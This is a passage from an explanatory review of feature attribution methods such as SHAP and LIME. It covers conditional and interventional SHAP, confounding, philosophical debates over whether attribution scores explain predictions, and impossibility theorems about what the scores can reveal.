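conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The bar restricts the average to cases with the known values, whereas X_rest ranges over the whole population.

Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to show the difference. Two features are always equal, and each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂ entirely. For the input (1, 1) the values are:

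| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Anyone who observes that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ and the output are also 1. But setting x₂ to 1 doesn't affect the output, which stays at 1/2 on average.

In conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4, so x₂, which the model ignores, gets as much credit as x₁, which determines the output. Interventional SHAP gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0.

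Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, their Kernel SHAP approximates it by assuming that the features are independent, which in effect computes the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional formula.

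Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same fault in a model of real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a patient's sex, for example, could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

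They also found that conditional scores can be extremely sensitive to noise if the analyst computes them directly from the training data. If no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, a single value identifies the patient. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives all ten features the same score, regardless of the model. Grouping similar patients together reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar patients must be to be grouped.

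Sundararajan and Najmi recommend SHAP with a single baseline input x′, which they call Baseline Shapley. Its value function is v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), so a feature that the model ignores always scores zero. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies a longer list of conditions than Lundberg and Lee's, and they show that Lundberg and Lee's own uniqueness theorem also needs a symmetry condition. Without symmetry, an analyst could switch the features from their baseline values to their input values in one fixed order and credit each with the resulting change in output. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), this gives the last feature all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

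### Inputs that never occur

In the example of the two equal features, interventional SHAP runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), although no such case exists. This is harmless there because the model ignores x₂. But the model f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ gives the same outputs as f = x₁ on all real inputs, while it outputs 11 on (1, 0) and −10 on (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives the features scores of 5.5 and −5, while conditional SHAP gives each 1/4. The interventional scores describe the formula accurately, but the two large effects mostly cancel in every real case, so the scores reveal little about how the model behaves in use.

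*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. To calculate the value of knowing the first two, interventional SHAP must combine them with other values of the third. The training data contains no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them depend on how it extrapolates. A developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs.

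*Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* (2021) sets two requirements for a score in medicine. The score should capture the effect of changing one feature, such as cholesterol, while the patient's other characteristics stay constant, and it should respect dependencies such as the one between height, weight and body mass index. These requirements can conflict. For example, a person who is 1.6 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms has a body mass index of 23.4, which cannot change while height and weight stay the same. If the index alone is changed in the data, the model will still return an output for the impossible combination.

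Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs but has other problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between versions of SHAP a "catch-22". It needs a separate conditional distribution for each possible set of known features, and 20 features have more than a million such sets. The analyst has to estimate these distributions from data, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in the estimates carry over into the scores.

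Conditional scores also change with the number of features the analyst includes. For the same model f = x₁, x₁ scores 1/2 if the analyst leaves out its copy x₂, 1/4 if x₂ is included, and 1/6 if another identical copy is added. Kumar and colleagues describe two fairness audits of one model, where a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a harmless one. The audits would produce different scores if only one of them included both features.

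Switching between versions of SHAP may not stabilise the ranking of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulates an outcome that depends on two correlated features and a third one, and compares two modes of the SHAP software for tree models. Both modes began to rank the correlated features reliably at the same difference between those features' true effects. The experiment tests only the software's approximations, which do not compute conditional SHAP exactly.

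People may prefer the less realistic calculation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* includes a variant that draws each unknown feature separately. This breaks even the dependencies among the unknown features, so the variant produces more inputs that could not occur in reality. The analysts in the study rated this variant the clearest.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think neither version is right in general. They call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". They illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts which of 25,535 participants in an American health survey would die within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to body mass index, which the model doesn't use, because it correlates with the inputs. Chen and colleagues see a use for this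 when a lender removes a sensitive feature from a model, because conditional scores can reveal that the remaining features still carry information about it.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares interventional and observational SHAP scores on a model trained on real loans to predict default. The test resets each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that have the highest scores. The predicted risk falls much faster when the order follows the interventional scores. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model like this one, a feature's interventional score is the amount by which the log odds of default change when that feature alone returns to its average. The test shows that interventional scores describe the model, but real applicants cannot always change one feature at a time.

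One study used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. It then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. When the model picked the wrong gene from a group, the conditional scores still gave some credit to the gene that affected the response.

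That makes conditional SHAP useful for choosing which genes to test next. It doesn't make the scores causal, because a gene can get credit merely for being correlated with a gene that affects the response. The simulation also avoided the hardest problems, because the genes determined the response, the response could not affect the genes, and no hidden factor influenced both.

Janzing and colleagues could accept all of this, since they asked how the inputs affect the output, which is a different question from the one the gene experiment answers. Kumar and colleagues' objection is harder to dismiss, because it applies even when the question is clearly about the model. An explanation of one applicant's prediction should not depend on how the model treats applicants who could not exist.

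### From the forecast to the storm

The barometer example shows how a score can identify a cause of a model's prediction but mislead about what causes storms. With the earlier figures, a forecasting model whose only input is the barometer reading would learn to predict a 72% chance of a storm after a drop and about 0.9% otherwise. Its average prediction would be 8%, so SHAP gives the reading a score of 64 percentage points after a drop.

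The attribution is correct as a causal claim about the forecast. If someone pushed the barometer needle down every morning, the model would predict a 72% chance of a storm every day, but storms would still come on 8% of days.

Suppose another model takes both the barometer reading and the atmospheric pressure as inputs. It predicts 80% when the pressure is low and 0% when it isn't, regardless of the reading. On a day when the pressure is low and the reading has dropped, interventional SHAP gives the pressure 72 points and the reading none. Conditional SHAP gives the pressure 40 and the reading 32. Salmon's rule would exclude the reading, because the pressure screens it off. The interventional scores match that rule here only because somebody measured the pressure and the model used it. For the model whose only input is the barometer reading, both versions of SHAP give the reading all the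 credit.

Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause, here the pressure, affects both the feature and the outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists confounding, reverse causation and selection bias among the relationships that attribution tools fail to tell apart.

Dillon and colleagues found two kinds of confounding in their simulated subscription service. Larger discounts lowered the model's prediction of renewal, even though discounts made renewal slightly more likely. This happened because sales staff gave bigger discounts to customers who seemed less interested, and no feature measured how much a customer needed the product. The scores for advertising were also misleading, because advertising had no effect on renewal but was correlated with recent upgrades and heavy use, which did affect renewal. The model relied on advertising because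 it summarised several real causes in one number.

The company had measured the confounders for advertising, so Dillon and colleagues could correct for them. They predicted advertising and renewal separately from the possible confounders, then checked whether the unexplained parts of the two were related. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). To do this, they had to specify which features might be confounders, and SHAP doesn't use that causal knowledge.

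A feature can get a high attribution score even in reverse causation, where the outcome causes the feature. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a doctor sees sneezing listed as evidence for flu. The score describes the model correctly, because entering "sneezing" raises the predicted probability of flu. But flu causes sneezing, and stopping the sneezing doesn't cure the flu. A model that estimates a flagpole's height from its shadow would likewise give the shadow a high score.

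Selection bias can arise when both the feature and the outcome affect which cases enter the data. Suppose a hospital admits only people who have at least one of two unrelated illnesses. Any patient without the first illness must have the second, so a model trained on the hospital's records would treat the absence of the first as strong evidence for the second, even though it is not evidence for it in the general population.

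In all of these cases, the model may predict very well and the scores may describe it perfectly, but the scores alone cannot show which case produced the pattern the model learned.

### Four ways to read a score

Afroogh and colleagues use a four-way table to combine the distinction between model and world with the distinction between causal and correlational. The examples here apply that table to the cases above.

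| | Read as a claim about the model | Read as a claim about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The tool correctly identifies a cause within the model. Example: the barometer reading raises the forecast. | The tool identifies a cause within the model, and the reader wrongly takes it for a cause in the world. Example: a company cuts discounts to increase renewals. |
| Correlational | The tool presents a correlation as a cause within the model. Example: conditional SHAP credits a body mass index that the model never sees. | The tool presents a correlation in the model as an explanation of the world. Example: conditional SHAP credits the barometer with the storm. |

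The table is useful because the errors need different remedies. Interventional SHAP removes the credit given to body mass index when the model doesn't use it. It does not help the company that cuts discounts, because the model does use discounts as the scores indicate.

Afroogh and colleagues say attribution tools blur these distinctions. If LIME highlights age in a loan decision, they write, it only points to a potential statistical association. It doesn't show whether age affects creditworthiness, stands in for something else or reflects past bias in the data. They are right that LIME can't answer any of those questions. But LIME computes the weight by changing the inputs and observing the output, so the weight is evidence that age affects this model's decisions for applicants similar to this one. They also note that a model can use a feature that isn't correlated with the outcome, such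 as a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The score then measures an effect on the model with no matching correlation in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the view that scores show only associations.

One example from Afroogh and colleagues confuses what a model relied on with what is clinically relevant. A study used integrated gradients on a language model that assigned brain scans to imaging protocols. The method highlighted words whose removal made the model perform much worse, but experts found that these were often generic terms and that the scores missed clinically decisive concepts. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the scores misrepresented the model's reasoning. However, if removing the words hurt performance, the model probably did rely on them. The scores may have correctly shown that the model used poor evidence.

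In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) simulated data with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true weights, repeating this 500 times. The rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights when the features were independent. When the correlations between features averaged about 0.2, the typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative.

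That is a strong warning for anyone who uses scores to learn what drives an outcome. Cickovic and Serafino also conclude that the methods obscure what drives the model, but this follows less easily. When features are correlated, a model can predict well with weights quite different from the true ones. Low agreement may therefore mean that SHAP described the model badly, or that it accurately described a model that had learned different weights.

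Afroogh and colleagues accept that, by default, these tools explain the model. But they reply that people use them in medicine and climate science, where words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage readers to infer real causes. Their complaint about how people present and interpret the scores is fair. They also reasonably advise using scores to suggest hypotheses about the world and requiring causal evidence for stronger claims.

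### The missing path from input to output

Woodward requires an explanation to show what would happen if things were different, and even a correct causal SHAP score gives only an average of many such answers. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the model f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, while the average output is 0, so the score for x is +2. The output is already at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but the positive score might lead that person to try to raise x further.

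A score also omits the steps between input and output. Janzing and colleagues list implementation invariance among the properties of integrated gradients and Shapley values, which means that two models that give the same output for every input receive the same scores. Suppose two lending models always produce the same outputs, but one uses an applicant's postcode to estimate local unemployment and the other uses it to estimate the applicant's ethnicity. The postcode gets the same score in both, although a regulator would care about the difference.

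Some attribution methods depend on how a model's computation is arranged, but their scores don't show that arrangement. Deep SHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, divides the credit layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi compare this to computing x₁x₂x₃ in two steps, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. If the model multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Someone who sees only the first set of scores cannot tell whether x₃ scores higher because it matters more or because it enters the calculation later.

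By Machamer and colleagues' standard, an attribution score is an incomplete explanation because it puts a number on the link between an input and the output without describing the activity that connects them. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and has to decide whether to take a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion, which the radiologist has already seen, but does not show what in the lesion led the model to its prediction.

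## The philosophical dispute over whether attributions explain

LIME and interventional SHAP describe how a model's inputs affect its output. Philosophers disagree about whether a list of such effects explains a prediction. Critics mostly argue that such a list lacks something an explanation needs, such as truth or an account of how the model works. Defenders mostly reply that scientists also rely on simplified and partly false accounts.

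### True explanations of opaque models

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from Hempel's requirement that an explanation be true. Without this requirement, Páez argues, the phlogiston theory, which explained burning by a substance that does not exist, would count as a genuine explanation. But giving a true explanation requires knowing either the inner workings of the thing being explained or everything that affects its probability. Páez thinks this is impossible for a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple units. Its training involves chance, and nobody can trace a decision to particular causal paths through the layers.

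This overstates the difficulty. Chance in training stops mattering once training is over, and anyone with access to the model can read all its weights. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, points out that finding causes inside a model should be easy as long as the model isn't still learning, doesn't predict at random and takes little compute to query. But people still lack an account short enough to understand.

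Páez also denies that changing a model's inputs, as LIME does, is real counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth can't work out what another eruption the size of Krakatoa would do to the climate, because that takes a theory of the atmosphere. Similarly, Páez argues, people who tinker with inputs only collect generalisations with "a very weak inductive base".

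The comparison with the climate is not quite fair, because an analyst can rerun a loan model with a different income and see what it actually predicts, whereas nobody can rerun 1883 without Krakatoa. Páez's objection still holds for untried inputs, since a handful of trials may be a poor guide to them.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher are more optimistic. They hold that four existing accounts of explanation (Hempel's deductive and statistical models, the causal-mechanical account and the newer mechanistic account) apply to deep neural networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. Páez (2024), in *Axe the X in XAI*, calls this view mistaken and adds that "explainability", as AI researchers use the word, bears little resemblance to the traditional concept of explanation.

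Even if Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher are right about networks, it doesn't follow that SHAP scores explain anything. A network's weights and input entail its output, so a full printout of the calculation has roughly the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation, even if it would be useless to a reader. SHAP scores and the average prediction also entail the output, because they add up to it. But the analyst has to run the model to get the scores, and they add up this way for every model and every input. The scores divide up the output but contain no law from which anyone could have predicted it.

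### Surrogates that are wrong on purpose

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining a complex model with a simpler one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports her view that such explanations "must be wrong", since if the simple model always agreed with the complex one, the complex one would be unnecessary. Rudin also holds that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

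This objection applies more strongly to LIME than to SHAP. LIME treats the model as linear near the input, which is usually false. An exact interventional SHAP score is an average of differences between the model's outputs, so it is true by definition. Readers may still mistake it, however, for the effect of changing one feature.

Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz describe a dilemma behind Rudin's objection, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes it up. People can understand modern networks only through simplifications. A completely accurate account would be as opaque as the network itself, and a simple one would be partly false.

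Will Fleisher accepts that LIME's surrogates are false and compares them to the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. On Sullivan's summary of Fleisher's case, LIME is like the gas law in that it simplifies, picks out the factors that make a difference and concentrates on one causal pattern. If LIME greys out everything in a photo except a cat's face, it gives the other patches a weight of zero. Those weights are literally false, but the user learns from them that the other patches hardly mattered.

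Fleisher concedes that a model's simplicity proves little, since anyone can invent a simple model that is false. Fleisher also concedes that successful uses of these methods may still be rare, and claims only that a false surrogate can, in principle, give real understanding.

Páez denies that opaque models have explanations but recommends simplified models of them. A metro map distorts distances but has to get the lines, stations and interchanges right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false. For Páez, a simplified model is suitable if it fits the original well enough, comes with clear information about its limits and makes sense to its intended user.

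Páez and Fleisher therefore disagree more about what to call LIME than about what it can do. Páez worries that the word "explanation" will lose its meaning if it covers anything that helps people understand a model. Páez also classes LIME as a device that shows only how outputs respond to inputs, rather than as a simplified model of the system. This classification is odd because LIME's surrogate is a linear approximation, and Páez counts linear approximations as simplified models.

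### Sullivan's test

Some false assumptions help and others mislead. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

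Sullivan's test, called SIDEs (Separating Idealization from Deceptive "Explanations"), has four steps:

1. Purpose. The analyst decides what the explanation is for and whether that purpose suits the setting. An applicant who wants to reverse a refusal needs different information from a developer looking for bugs.
2. Idealisation practice. The analyst identifies the kind of idealisation involved and justifies it for that purpose. Sullivan assumes, as a working hypothesis, that attribution methods aim at what philosophers call minimalist idealisation, which keeps the few factors that make a difference and distorts only the others.
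3. Ideals and rules. The analyst states the values behind the practice, in this case simplicity and isolating the factors that make a difference, and turns them into a rule that an experiment can check.
4. Explanations for users. The analyst studies whether users understand the purpose and limits of what they see.

An idealisation succeeds if it passes every step and the steps fit together. For the third step Sullivan considers three rules. Let b be the black-box model, e the explanation model, X the full set of input features, and Iₑ the features that e treats as irrelevant:

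map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x

elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of Iₑ

prob: P(rule(x)) > t for every input x

Map requires the two models to give the same output for every input. Elimination requires the black box's decision to stay the same when the analyst removes any of the supposedly irrelevant features. Prob relaxes either rule by requiring only that it hold with probability above a threshold t.

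Sullivan sees a risk of failure at the first step, because LIME's inventors wanted to establish trust, and there is more than one kind of trust. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people trust a decision only if they understand the reasons for it. The risk at the last step is that the methods are flexible enough for a company to show users only the explanations they find agreeable.

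The main failure is at the third step. For map, Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination, but considers it a bad sign that researchers have built models whose most important feature did not show up in LIME's and SHAP's explanations. Prob is easier to satisfy, but even a threshold of 80% may be too low for someone who wants to know the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one, though it might be enough for debugging.

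Map is a harsh test for LIME, which aims to match the model only near one input. Elimination is a fairer test, and SHAP can fail it even when the scores are exact and no one intends to deceive. Take the model f = 2x₁x₂ − x₂, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Changing x₂ to 1 first lowers the output from 0 to −1, but changing it after x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1. SHAP averages these two effects, giving x₂ a score of 0, while x₁ gets a score of 1. Yet resetting x₂ to 0, as if it were irrelevant, would lower the output from 1 to 0.

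Sullivan objects that Fleisher discusses what attribution methods aim for without checking whether they achieve it. Fleisher's defence still holds, because it is a claim about what is possible, but it gives no reason to trust a particular chart.

Sullivan considers using several methods together as a remedy, as chemists use two models of molecular bonding that make incompatible assumptions. An attack designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so a combination would be harder to fool. This approach would still need a rule for combining conflicting results, and several explanations at once may confuse users. Sullivan also considers whether these methods belong to a new kind of idealisation. Scientists usually ignore local details to find a general pattern, whereas a local explanation distorts the general pattern to describe a single case.

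### Missing error rates and follow-up questions

Watson accepts that attribution methods seek causes and holds them to Woodward's conditions. An explanation must be at least approximately accurate, imply the actual output for the actual input, and give the correct, different output for some other input. In Watson's example, a model diagnoses Jack, who has no symptoms, with a rare disease whose treatment is dangerous. If lowering only the heart rate in Jack's record makes the model drop the diagnosis, heart rate was causally responsible for the prediction.

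Watson first objects that the software leaves unclear whether it is explaining the model or Jack's body. Like Chen and colleagues, Watson would use interventional scores to learn about the model and conditional scores to learn about the world. Watson adds that a doctor would also need a causal model of the body to learn about the disease.

The second complaint rests on a principle Watson borrows from the philosopher Deborah Mayo: a test supports a claim only if it would probably have exposed the claim's flaws. A good test rarely reports an effect that does not exist and rarely misses one that does. LIME and SHAP charts usually don't include either error rate or show how far from the input the explanation holds.

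That distance can determine whether a feature appears to count for or against a prediction. Suppose the model is f = x³ − x and the input is x = 0. If an analyst fits a straight line to variants spread evenly within a distance r of the input, the line's slope is 3r²/5 − 1. The slope is −0.85 at r = 0.5 and 1.4 at r = 2. At r ≈ 1.29 it is zero, and the feature seems not to matter.

Watson suggests reporting each weight and its standard error for a range of distances, and abandoning the linear explanation if they vary a lot. Repeating the sampling would help measure the uncertainty, but it would take away much of the speed that makes these methods attractive. LIME's inventors have since proposed "anchors", simple conditions that guarantee a minimum precision near the input.

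This is a serious criticism of the standard software, but analysts can fix the problem without giving up attribution. The criticism also applies differently to SHAP. Watson describes both methods as finding something like a tangent to the model at the input, but SHAP compares the input with a baseline that may be far away. SHAP has no neighbourhood whose size could change the result, but the choice of baseline can change it just as much.

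Watson's third complaint is that the methods treat an explanation as a finished product, although explaining something well usually takes a conversation. Jack wants to know what he can do about his condition, preferably without invasive treatment. His doctor wants to recognise the disease earlier in other patients. Both will have follow-up questions that they can't answer from a fixed chart.

An analyst can answer some of these questions by running SHAP again with a different baseline, such as comparing Jack with healthy men of his age instead of the average patient. But the analyst has to know that the baseline determines the contrast and choose it to suit the question. Watson found few interactive tools, and none in wide use.

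### The apple labelled "phone"

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which a separate method is chosen for each question and user. They accept that it works for narrow purposes, as when LIME helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But they quote Rudin's complaint that such methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing", and they don't think that applying more of them would solve the problem.

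Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could correctly highlight the label, but Kästner and Crook object that this does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

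A highlighted label would still show which part of this picture led to "phone", and someone could check by removing the label. The discovery about the units applies to many pictures, including ones with other objects and other words. Testing thousands of labelled objects might uncover the same pattern, but Kästner and Crook point out that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed the problem.

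Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the parts and working out how they function together. They describe work by Chris Olah and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1. One group of connected units in the network, spread over five layers and using about 50,000 parameters, detects curves. The early units respond to simple patterns, later ones combine these into lines and early curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. One of the researchers then built an artificial curve detector that worked in the same way, setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

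Opponents can reply that large models are too complicated for a search for mechanisms, but Kästner and Crook answer that patterns recur within a network, so nobody has to inspect every parameter. Opponents can also object that models may use features for which people have no concepts, to which Kästner and Crook respond that scientists regularly invent new concepts. A third objection is that the work is too slow to keep up with new models, but they argue that findings about one model may carry over to others. They admit that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They also regard the search for mechanisms and attribution methods as complementary, because researchers can use attribution methods as tools in that search.

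### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Oh defends post-hoc methods for the more limited purpose of helping scientists learn about the world. The first part of the defence, "mediated understanding", is that scientists learn from a model indirectly. An explanation of the model suggests a hypothesis, which experts judge against what they already know and then test on data. The second part, "bounded factivity", is that the explanation may be inaccurate as long as its users know its limits and don't claim more than they have tested.

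Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of stained pancreas tissue. The best model relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than beta cells, the insulin-producing cells that researchers have traditionally focused on. Analysing the models also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was shorter in people with diabetes.

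The study is good evidence that attributions can suggest where to look. However, the claim about fat cells rests on the distances the team measured, not on attribution scores. If the attributions had been wrong, the measurements would probably have shown no difference, and the researchers would have lost some time. The result is also an association, so the hypothesis that fat cells harm nearby islets still needs to be tested.

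Oh answers Rudin by arguing that every interpretable model simplifies the world, so anyone who accepts one should also accept a simplified explanation of a black box. This overlooks that a surrogate simplifies a model that already simplifies the world, so the surrogate's errors can add to the model's.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues also worry that people will read explanations as confirming what they already believe. Oh replies that human experts have the same bias and we still listen to them. That is true, but the shared bias is a reason to check both the experts and the explanations.

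Oh also draws on Juan Durán's view that people can justifiably believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the steps. Reliability may justify Jack in believing his diagnosis, but it does not explain why he got it. In Watson's story, the software company assures Jack that the model is very accurate, and that answer leaves him dissatisfied.

Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria, and this is the largest gap in Oh's defence. Without such criteria, a user cannot tell an explanation with acceptable limits from one that is wrong. Sullivan's elimination rule could be one such criterion, but somebody would have to apply it to each prediction.

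### LIME and SHAP against the seven requirements

The marks in the table apply to questions about the model and assume interventional SHAP. SHAP's mark for interventions depends on how strictly one reads Woodward. With a single baseline input, subtracting all the SHAP scores from the prediction gives the model's output for the baseline. SHAP therefore describes one alternative correctly, and the conditions Watson uses require only that. But it doesn't generally give the effect of changing one feature.

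| Requirement | LIME | SHAP | Whose argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevance | Met under conditions: the surrogate fits well near the input | Met under conditions: features the model ignores score zero, but so can features that matter | Janzing and colleagues in favour; Sullivan against |
| 2. Direction from cause to effect | Met | Met | Janzing and colleagues; Watson |
| 3. Answers about interventions | Met under conditions: the change is small and the fit is good | Met under conditions: all features return to a single baseline together | Watson in favour; Páez and Kumar and colleagues against |
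| 4. Parts and their organisation | Not met | Not met | Machamer and colleagues; Kästner and Crook |
| 5. Scope beyond the single case | Met under conditions: the analyst measures how far the surrogate holds | Not met: the scores belong to one input | Watson on LIME; Kästner and Crook on both |
| 6. Truth, or a justified idealisation | Met under conditions: the distortions do not affect the decision | Met under conditions: the scores are exact and the reader treats them as averages | Fleisher in favour of LIME; Sullivan finds that both currently fail |
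| 7. Testability | Met under conditions: the analyst checks the surrogate on new variants | Met under conditions: the analyst estimates the error in the scores | Watson, who finds that the standard software does neither |

Conditional SHAP does worse on the first two requirements, because it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. For questions about the world, neither LIME nor SHAP meets the first three requirements without further causal evidence. Klein and colleagues, for instance, would need an experiment on living tissue to find out whether fat cells damage the islets.

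## Proofs about what attribution scores cannot reveal

A SHAP score averages the answers to many what-if questions. Several mathematical results show that, for many models, no method can reliably use the scores to work out how one particular change to the input would affect the prediction.

### Reading a score as a statistical test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, treat the reading of scores as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise a model's output. There are two hypotheses:

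H₀: the increase would not raise the output

H₁: the increase would raise the output

The user sees the scores and applies some rule, possibly a random one, to choose between the hypotheses. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer for any model where H₁ is true, and its specificity is the lowest for any model where H₀ is true. If the user guesses without using the scores, sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1. For example, answering "H₁" 90% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1.

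The theorem states that, under two assumptions, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

By this measure, then, no rule does better than guessing.

The model f(x) = x² shows how a score can mislead. Let x = 0.1, with a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. There is only one feature, so completeness determines its SHAP score:

φ = f(0.1) − E[f(X)] = 0.01 − 1/3 ≈ −0.32

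Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the output from 0.01 to 0.04, although a reader may take the negative score to mean that the output would fall.

Reversing the interpretation of the sign doesn't help. Sliding the curve 0.2 to the right and moving the piece that then extends beyond x = 1 to the left-hand end gives a new model, equal to (x − 0.2)² for x of at least −0.8 and (x + 1.8)² below that. At x = 0.1 it also outputs 0.01, its average is also 1/3, and its score is also −0.32, but a small increase in x now lowers the output. Any rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both models, although the correct answers are opposite.

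The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those models. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the input can vary while its behaviour elsewhere compensates. Neural networks easily satisfy this second assumption.

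The proof generalises the sliding curve. If a model adds up one function gⱼ for each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients give feature j the score gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]. This score depends only on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline, but the hypotheses concern the function's shape near the input. One can choose any shape there and adjust the function further away until the average gives the desired score. Two models can therefore have identical scores even though H₀ is true for one and H₁ for the other. A rule that uses only the scores answers "H₁" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so the two sum to at most 1.

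The theorem doesn't cover LIME, gradients or SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input) because their scores are not complete. In the x² example, the gradient at x = 0.1 is 0.2, which correctly indicates that a small increase in x raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work, but conditional and interventional SHAP are the same when there is only one feature, so the x² example applies to both.

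### Trained networks and direct queries

A theorem about possible models doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces the problematic ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore includes experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, with ten retrained networks for each dataset and 20 test inputs. The experiments compare SHAP, integrated gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME on two tasks. The first is recourse, which means finding which way to change a feature to get a better output. The second is detecting whether the model relies on a spurious feature, one that it should ignore.

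SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. The theorem does not cover the other three methods, but they were also unreliable, and their results varied between datasets. The networks were trained in the ordinary way and were not designed to defeat attribution methods.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. To find how the output of f(x) = x² changes when x increases from 0.1 to 0.2, a user only needs to run the model at those two values. More complicated questions take more runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change within a certain range would lower the output, and 5% of the changes in that range would. The probability that 60 random trials find none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

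The calculation shows that tinkering with inputs can give quite a strong basis for generalisation if the user specifies the range and samples from it at random. Páez had complained that the basis was weak. The trials reveal little about changes outside the range, and they may miss a rare exception within it. The user must also know what to ask, but people often look at a SHAP chart because they don't yet have a specific question.

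### When the deciding feature scores zero

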